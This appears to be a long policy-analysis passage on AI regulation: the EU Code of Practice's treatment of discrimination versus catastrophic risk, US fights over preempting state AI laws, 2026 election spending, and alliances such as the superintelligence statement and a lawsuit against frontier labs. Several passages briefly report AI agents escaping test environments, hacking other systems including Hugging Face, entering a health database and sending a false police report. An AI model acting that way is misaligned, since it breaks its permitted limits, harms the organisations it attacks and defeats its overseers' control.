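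Pressure from companies is a better explanation. According to the campaign groups' letter, the drafters wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by adopting methods many companies already used. The companies had written those methods mainly for severe misuse and loss of control, and the letter's signatories found only one company whose published framework dealt meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material. A code built on existing practice would therefore have tended to leave out discrimination even if nobody had mentioned extinction. However, the companies' frameworks had grown partly out of worries about catastrophe. Torchio and Goodger add that industry had privileged access to the Commission and that the Trump administration tried to influence the talks. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed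 to the weaker draft.

Carey suggests another cause, that developers steer such codes towards risks they can measure. This doesn't explain the treatment of discrimination well, because researchers have been measuring bias in AI for years, while tests for loss of control are much newer and harder to interpret.

### What the final Code requires

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed the critics' objections. It still distinguishes between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcomed it for no longer doing so. Every signatory must assess the four named risks. It must also list other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, analyse them, and decide which are systemic.

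Suppose several recruitment firms build tools on the same model, and the tools mark down applicants with foreign names. The model's developer has to consider discrimination when it lists possible systemic risks. It then has to ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, whether it has a significant impact on the EU market, and whether it can spread through other companies' products. The risk plainly can spread that way, but if older models were just as biased, the developer could decide that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop there. If the risk meets all three conditions, the developer must describe how the harm could happen, test the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if it isn't, as it must for the named risks. Chemical weapons are a named risk, so a developer can't use the same reasoning to avoid testing whether its model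 would help someone make a nerve agent.

This improves on the third draft because a developer must go through the process and report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. But the developer still decides first which risks are systemic. Benifei and a colleague called the result a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Torchio and Goodger, who thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their help, want the AI Office to give discrimination a firmer place in the list.

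### AlgorithmWatch's alternative

Two months after the Code appeared, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The organisation says it takes both present and long-term risks seriously, including those from highly capable models, but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus.

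They have three main objections. The first is that people who treat general intelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. The second is that estimates of its dangers are personal judgements that look like measurements, and remain so when longtermists multiply them by an almost unlimited number of future lives. The third is that these calculations seem neutral because everybody opposes extinction, but they leave out values such as dignity, which nobody can count in the same way.

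Loi and colleagues also describe a route to disaster that they think longtermists neglect, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies cooperate badly, and countries that can't cooperate fail to deal with threats to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though they admit that their claim of bias against such long causal chains needs more research. If they are right, protecting rights also reduces existential risk, and the Code's two kinds of risk are less separate than they look.

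Like the objection from Richards and colleagues, this criticism doesn't apply to people who worry about extinction for the sake of those now alive. Loi and colleagues also write that genuine dialogue is "impossible" while longtermist methods dominate, but ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society had signed the same letter six months earlier. They also argue that longtermism suits AI companies because it concerns risks that don't threaten their business. The companies' fight against SB 1047 suggests that they considered rules on such risks harmful. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from the funder Open Philanthropy for AI safety research as evidence that the field gets too much money, but they give no comparable figure for work on present harms.

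### Two schemes on different timetables

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and companies that signed the Code had a one-year grace period. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Most of the duties on high-risk uses were due to start on the same day, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The delay undermined the drafters' argument for moving discrimination to the second list, which was that the rest of the Act would deal with it. By December 2026 the Commission could fine a company for failing to assess loss of control, but many of the rules against biased hiring or lending systems had yet to apply, although older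 laws against discrimination still covered them.

Talk of extinction probably had little to do with the delay. The private bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems needed up to three years, and by May 2025 the Commission was already considering a pause if the standards ran into trouble. Lawmakers were also still addressing present harms. The new law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, two harms that the Code had left to developers' judgement.

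The first big test of the Commission's powers is likely to concern loss of control and cyber-attacks. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Both companies had signed the Code, promising to assess systemic risks during development as well as after release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think this kind of exemption means the law doesn't cover such tests.

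Having two schemes prevented some of the confusion seen in California. Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, a complaint that doesn't apply to the AI Act. The two schemes also made it easier for groups with different fears to support the same law. But they did not settle whether "systemic" describes a harm that spreads widely or one that only the most powerful models can cause. Discrimination through a popular model fits the first meaning, and help with a biological weapon fits the second. Settling the question would take a case against a developer that had looked at discrimination and decided it wasn't systemic. An investigation of escaped agents won't settle it, because loss of control and cyber-attacks are on the compulsory list under either meaning.

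## The fight over federal preemption of US state AI laws

American states have passed separate laws for separate AI problems, unlike the European Union, which wrote one broad law. By the middle of 2025 they were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. That spring, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban would have blocked laws against very different harms, so it united opponents who had little else in common. The Senate removed it, but the Trump administration and members of both parties have since looked for narrower ways to override state laws.

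### One clause against many kinds of law

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. For ten years, the bill would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. They could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like any other technology, such as fraud statutes.

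The Senate was considering the bill under budget rules, which let a simple majority pass it but exclude provisions that have little to do with federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, under which a state that regulated AI could not draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. In principle a state could keep its laws by giving up its share, though opponents argued that the wording also endangered grants from a much larger broadband programme.

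In both versions, the drafters targeted state laws by the technology they regulated rather than the harm they were meant to prevent. The table gives examples of what the ban threatened.

| State or local measure | Claim about AI behind it |
|---|---|
| Laws in many states against deceptive deepfakes of election candidates | Misuse |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from imitations of their voices | Misuse and present harms |
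| New York City's rule that employers audit hiring software for bias | Present harms |
| California's bill on companion chatbots for children, then before the legislature | Present harms |
| State safety rules for driverless cars | Unreliability |
| New York's RAISE Act, which legislators passed that June | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |

### What the opponents feared

Forty state attorneys general, Republicans and Democrats, wrote to Congress in May about harms their states were already fighting, including AI-made sexual images, deepfakes that mislead voters, spam calls and software that landlords use to set rents. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised similar concerns in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, defending state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars.

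Other opponents had narrower concerns. Parents whose children had died from online harms asked lawmakers to remove the ban, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Musicians wanted to keep laws like Tennessee's. Unions wanted states to remain free to limit automated hiring, firing and surveillance at work. Republican governors objected to Washington taking over a state power, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called the ban's removal a "monumental win" for them.

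People worried about catastrophe had different laws in mind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times article that June. He described tests in which advanced models had behaved in alarming ways, and asked for a national rule requiring developers to disclose how they test for serious risks. Such a rule could then replace state laws. Amodei objected to overriding state laws without a national replacement, but a governor who cared about states' rights would still have disliked his proposal.

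Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, also opposed the ban. They agree on very little, but both have long attacked the power of large technology companies.

Most of these opponents objected to the same ban but kept their arguments separate. The attorneys general did not base their case on loss of control, and the bereaved parents could object without having a view on biological weapons. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican member of the House, came closest to combining two arguments. She had voted for the bill in May and later said she had not known that the ban was in it. After the Senate vote she wrote that "federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now" (The Markup, 2025). States' rights and human safety are separate reasons, since a federal law stricter than any state's would serve safety at the expense of states'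 rights.

### The compromise and the vote

A few days before the vote, Cruz offered part of the coalition what it wanted. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it from ten years to five and exempt certain laws, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz said the deal protected children and creative artists. But even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a company could have argued that almost any child-safety rule did. The deal gave no comparable protection to laws on biased hiring or catastrophic harm.

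Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day, citing "problems with the language". Her brief agreement suggests that the coalition was loose. Her main concerns were children and Nashville's musicians, and she could consider a deal that would have left New York's RAISE Act unprotected. If the wording had satisfied her, the ban might have survived in some form, and Cruz maintained that it could have "passed easily" with her support.

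Blackburn, Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, then sponsored an amendment to remove the ban. On 1 July, the Senate approved it by 99 votes to 1, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group that had opposed the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted no.

The 99-1 count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the ban once his deal had collapsed. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta had treated the ban as a top priority and that Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had supported it. Republicans had a small majority and every Democrat opposed the ban, so a few Republican dissenters could defeat it. The clause's breadth clearly helped produce those dissenters by giving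 each of them a state law to defend. There is less evidence that the AI safety groups changed any senator's vote.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption had reasonable arguments. A company that sells hiring software nationwide could face dozens of different definitions of bias, audit schedules and applicant notices. A large company can pay lawyers to track them, but a start-up with five employees may have to stay out of some states. California can also end up setting rules for a product used everywhere, although voters in other states never elected its legislators. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, later used the same argument for a federal safety bill, preferring uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", as quoted by Capitol Releases.

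Supporters also argued that if state rules slowed American developers but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose its lead in a technology with military uses.

These arguments apply to some state laws much better than to others. The burden on small firms is a serious objection to rules on hiring or lending software, but California's SB 53 places most of its duties on large companies. Competition with China is a reason to worry about rules that delay new models, but hardly a reason to strike down a law against fake sexual images. State rules also do not always conflict, since a developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting a serious incident will usually meet California's too. The supporters combined good reasons for overriding particular laws into a case for overriding nearly all of them. The complaint about a patchwork also supports a common federal standard, which the 2025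 ban did not contain.

### The executive order of December 2025

That November, Republican leaders again sought support for new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge those laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false answers. California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive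 order* (2025).

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. He told them that the bill should not override state laws on child safety, most questions about data centres, or state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions addressed the concerns of many of the Republicans who had broken ranks in July, but they did not cover laws against biased hiring or laws on catastrophic harm.

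The administration also pressured individual states. In Utah, it urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia made his defiance part of his campaign and won his contest for a state Senate seat in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by then states were passing more AI laws than before the order.

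In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposals for a national framework. The proposals combined preemption with promises to protect children and to keep data centres from raising household electricity bills. Both promises addressed complaints common among voters of both parties. Neither would have helped someone rejected for a job by biased software, or reassured someone who feared that developers would lose control of a model.

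### From a ban on state laws to a trade

The next proposals would have imposed federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It covered the most capable models, cybersecurity and help for displaced workers, among other subjects. One clause would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*).

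The word "development" was meant to separate rules for building a model from rules for using one, but developers often have to prevent harms that appear only in use. If a state requires a chatbot to avoid sexual conversations with children, the developer may have to change its training. Critics therefore disagreed with the sponsors about how much the clause covered. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, thought the clause would trade away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which quotes her, described the draft's effect on state laws as narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a different complaint from a safety group, that the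 plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the part on advanced models. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors also changed which state laws the bill would preempt.

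| Proposal | State laws it would override | Laws left to the states | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | General laws that treat AI like other technology | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most of the same laws, for five years | Some laws on children and artists, if not too burdensome | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of models, for three years | Laws on the use of AI, though critics doubted this | Duties for developers of advanced models |
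| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on the catastrophic risks that the bill itself covers, with no end date | Child safety, privacy, consumer protection, procurement | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Not yet public | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and a power to block models |

In 2025, Cruz offered to spare state laws on children and artists, but he left laws on catastrophic harm exposed to preemption with no federal substitute. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would instead override only the state laws on catastrophic harm and replace them with federal duties, leaving state laws on present harms in place.

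This separation weakened some of the opposition. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad, but it called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far. *ICYMI*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, attributes the change to the narrower clause. The safety group Encode also welcomed the revision, though it said some important issues remained. Its statement appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection from Trahan's office that naturally favours praise. Several of those quoted there mentioned the previous weeks' events, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Those incidents may have made safety groups more willing to accept a federal bill, whatever its effect on state laws.

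Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, was more critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson objected that state laws would lapse at once while the new system of private auditors would take years to build. He also feared that loose drafting could extend the preemption clause from catastrophic risk to "safety issues created by AI for patients and consumers". In ordinary language, a hospital's faulty diagnostic system and a model that helps make a pathogen are both safety problems. If a court read the clause that broadly, a federal law about catastrophic risk could override a state law about medical AI.

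In the Senate, Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar began work on a separate bill. According to Reuters reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could go to court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

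Cruz described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. That description covers misuse but leaves open whether the bill would also address a model that escapes its developer's control. Which state laws the bill would override matters at least as much, and that has not been published. A bill that displaced only state laws on catastrophic harm would resemble the FRONTIER Act, but one that also displaced laws on hiring and deepfakes would remove protections unrelated to weapons in exchange for a federal rule about weapons.

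Congress treated some present harms separately. One bill, listed by the law firm Steptoe (2026), would let victims of fake sexual images sue the people who make them, and the Senate passed it in January. But no bill overriding state AI laws had become law by early December 2026, and the privacy group EPIC was still contesting the administration's efforts to override them without one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

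### The money behind the two sides

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and a promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

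By April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A tracker run by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, lists $75.1 million for Leading the Future's PACs. An affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors may account for some of the difference.

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. According to WYSU (2026), a public radio station, Anthropic announced in February that it would give $20 million to a related non-profit, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its money on elections, but that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Anthropic's position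 was therefore close to the one Amodei had taken in 2025, that preemption could be acceptable if a good enough federal law came with it.

In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. More than a quarter of that went on one candidate in a primary. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. (Sledge's count is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two together.)

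Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to building data centres. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin's side had an interest in that explanation, and $15 million of advertising in Bores's favour would also help explain his rise. Both leading candidates backed the same safety law, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted one.

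### Advertisements with little about AI

The networks did not always tell voters what they were fighting about. One advertisement by a Leading the Future affiliate promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". It never explicitly mentioned AI, only investment in technology to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The affiliate spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won his primary. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, praised AI in an advertisement and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit", according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). These are only two advertisements out of many, but neither discussed a specific danger from AI.

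Some candidates did make AI an issue, usually through data centres. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and tied her to the cost of living. Graham lost despite at least $4 million in support from groups linked to Leading the Future.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
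| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, depending on the count | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from the Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

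Both networks had disappointments, so the results were not a clear victory for the safety side. They are also weak evidence of what voters think about AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to rapid AI development. But without the same figure for the Republicans who kept their seats, we can't tell whether those records hurt them. Republicans lost many races that November partly because of prices, corruption and Trump's unpopularity.

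Opposition to data centres was easier to measure because people voted on it directly, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. The results do not show whether voters were worried about electricity use, noise, or what the models inside the data centres could do.

Leading the Future had noticed the public mood before November. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects states to keep writing their own AI laws after the midterms, but thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard with tougher oversight.

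## Alliances of people with different fears

The opponents of the ban on state AI laws each had a law to defend, but they never wrote down a common set of demands. Other alliances did write down shared demands. Between October 2025 and November 2026, people who disagreed about which AI danger mattered most signed the same statements and spoke at the same event.

### The superintelligence statement

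On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in 2023, released a one-sentence statement. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories.

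The two conditions address different fears. A signatory who worries about jobs needs the condition about public consent, because an extremely capable AI that always obeyed its owner might satisfy the scientists and still put millions out of work. Someone who worries about loss of control relies more on the condition about scientific agreement. The statement does not say who would decide that scientists agree or that the public consents.

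People also understood the ban in different ways. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) set a higher bar, describing it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Another, Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

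The press release prominently names Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, but it quotes none of them. Hinton had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Bannon explained his position at an event the following year, where he talked about China and the power of technology companies. Rice's career suggests that she is concerned about national security, but her former job is poor evidence of her reasons.

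The signatories Hardin quotes had very different worries. Yoshua Bengio wanted AI that could not harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use", which covers both loss of control and misuse. Russell cited the developers' own view that the technology has a significant chance of causing extinction. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous.

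The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies" for the sake of advertising, and said this was what the companies really meant by superintelligence. His complaint is about present harms, and the prohibition on superintelligence he signed would do little about them, because a chatbot doesn't need to be superintelligent to manipulate a child.

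The institute also overstated its polling. Its president, Max Tegmark, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll, 5% of people supported the current unregulated development of AI, and 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Someone can want more regulation without opposing superintelligence, so 64% is the better measure of support for the statement.

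### Thirty-three demands

In March 2026 the institute gathered a similar range of supporters for a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles include the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. The table groups the principles by the claim about AI that each mainly relates to, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Claim or concern | Demands |
|---|---|
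| Loss of control | Humans stay in charge; they can understand and override AI; no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; an off-switch; no systems that copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; independent review of highly autonomous systems |
| Permanent loss of human influence | No development that irreversibly limits humanity's options |
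| Present harms to children, relationships, privacy and freedom | No exploitation of children; no stunting of their growth; tests of chatbots for effects on mental health; no addictive design; protection of family and community bonds; rights over personal data; no exploitation of emotional data; protection of liberty; no weakening of users' abilities |
| Jobs and concentrated power | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight; AI that solves real problems; democratic consent to major changes in work and society; no undue company influence over rules |
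| Misuse and deception | Labels on AI-generated content; AI that identifies itself as artificial |
| Unreliability | Honest claims about what systems can do; trustworthy and reliable AI; AI that meets professional duties in fields such as medicine and law |
| Several claims at once | No use of AI to escape liability; liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards; ways to find out why a system caused harm |
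| None of these | No legal personhood for AI |

Only seven of the 33 demands are mainly about loss of control or a permanent loss of human influence, and the declaration does not mention extinction. It also has little on deliberate attacks. Independent safety standards might include tests for weapons knowledge, but no demand deals specifically with a terrorist who asks a model how to make a pathogen.

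The demand for criminal penalties explicitly addresses two fears. The penalties would apply to executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children and to executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. A bereaved parent and a researcher who fears catastrophe could both support the demand, and a legislature could enact either half alone.

The endorsers included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, evangelical groups, and campaigners for a pause in AI development. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, signed alongside Bannon, Bengio and Rice. So did Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who in 2023 had regarded the fear of extinction as a diversion. She may not have changed her mind, since the declaration contains a good deal about privacy and corporate power. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed it but published a note saying that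 some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Legislators could have seen where the agreement was weak if more endorsers had published notes like that.

### Sanders and Bannon at the same event

The institute gathered many of these people in Washington on 15 September 2026 for its Pro-Human Assembly, a few days after leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026), the event also drew actors, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

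Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, said that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The treaty would do little for workers whom existing models could replace. But jobs were not Sanders's only reason, since he had held a Senate briefing on AI's dangers the week before.

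Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and asked for executive action. He called on the United States to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party immediately and deal with regulation at home afterwards (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He would deny China all American chips and technology.

Sanders's plan depends on China's consent, while Bannon's is meant to work without it. A government could try both by using access to chips as a bargaining tool, but it would have to decide what it wanted in return. The two plans also fit different fears. An AI that escapes human control is dangerous whichever country built it, which is a reason to seek a treaty. Cutting China off makes more sense to someone who mainly fears a rival's power. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited the same rivalry to argue against any moratorium, saying China would overtake the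 United States.

The two men did agree about the technology industry's political power. Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs, and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, though the timing alone doesn't show that the assembly persuaded her. Earlier that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, so the assembly didn't prompt it.

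The alliance drew attacks from both left and right. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the union leaders of allying with "the fascist right", objecting to their allies rather than to any claim about AI. From the right, Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, treated the speakers, the declaration's endorsers and a group seeking a treaty between America and China as one "anti-AI movement" preoccupied with science fiction. He preferred to regulate AI's actual dangers like those of other products, but parts of the declaration call for that. For example, it asks companies to test chatbots before release as they would test drugs. His suspicion that the movement serves a deal with China doesn't fit Bannon either. His complaint that the movement had trouble saying what the threat was is stronger, since its members named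 several.

### Using the warnings of people one distrusts

Other groups had to decide how to treat warnings from the companies themselves. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and war, distrusts AI executives. In the group's *Statement* (2026), published the day before the assembly, director Evan Greer says that the public can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should "take them seriously" about the danger.

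Greer thus draws no conclusions from these executives' motives, although she also says that people can't really trust anything they say. She wants lawmakers to listen instead to independent experts and the communities most affected. She also wants rules that don't undermine open models or protect the largest companies from competition. Many critics of SB 1047 had asked for the same thing.

Her demand covers harm that AI companies have already done as well as future harm. She uses the word "existential" less carefully. She says unregulated AI is an existential threat to "human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself", whether people use AI to kill each other or swarms of AI agents do the damage. Evidence of mass surveillance supports only the warning about rights.

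The consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits made more direct use of the executives' words when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They asked a judge to stop further development of the most advanced models under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they consider unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

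An AI executive's warning is good evidence that the company knew of a danger, which may matter in a legal case about its business practices. It is much weaker evidence of how likely the danger is, because the executive may sincerely believe the warning and still be mistaken.

The plaintiffs described the danger in two ways. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with loss of control. It cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and later incidents in which AI agents allegedly got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers in its headline to systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". Bioweapons are mainly a misuse risk, whereas the complaint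 says the agents acted without human control. A freeze could limit both dangers in future models.

The lawsuit also suggests that the spring alliance lasted. Three of the plaintiffs, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed the pro-human declaration. They might have worked together without it, and by November they were asking for something much narrower than the 33 demands.

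### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warns that such AI could "concentrate power and escape human control". It also says the company has used its reputation for safety to attract investors while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion.

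The signatories included Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement for faster AI development. Gary Marcus also signed, as did Émile Torres, who popularised the TESCREAL charge with Timnit Gebru. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes this range partly to wording so vague that almost anyone could accept it.

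The phrase "self-serving regulation" is the clearest example because it covers two opposite complaints. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Dellinger explains that Verdon fears Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on its competitors. A strict new licensing law might satisfy the center but would confirm Verdon's fear. The center's complaint is open to dispute because Anthropic had supported SB 53 and, more cautiously, SB 1047, though a company can weaken a bill before supporting it.

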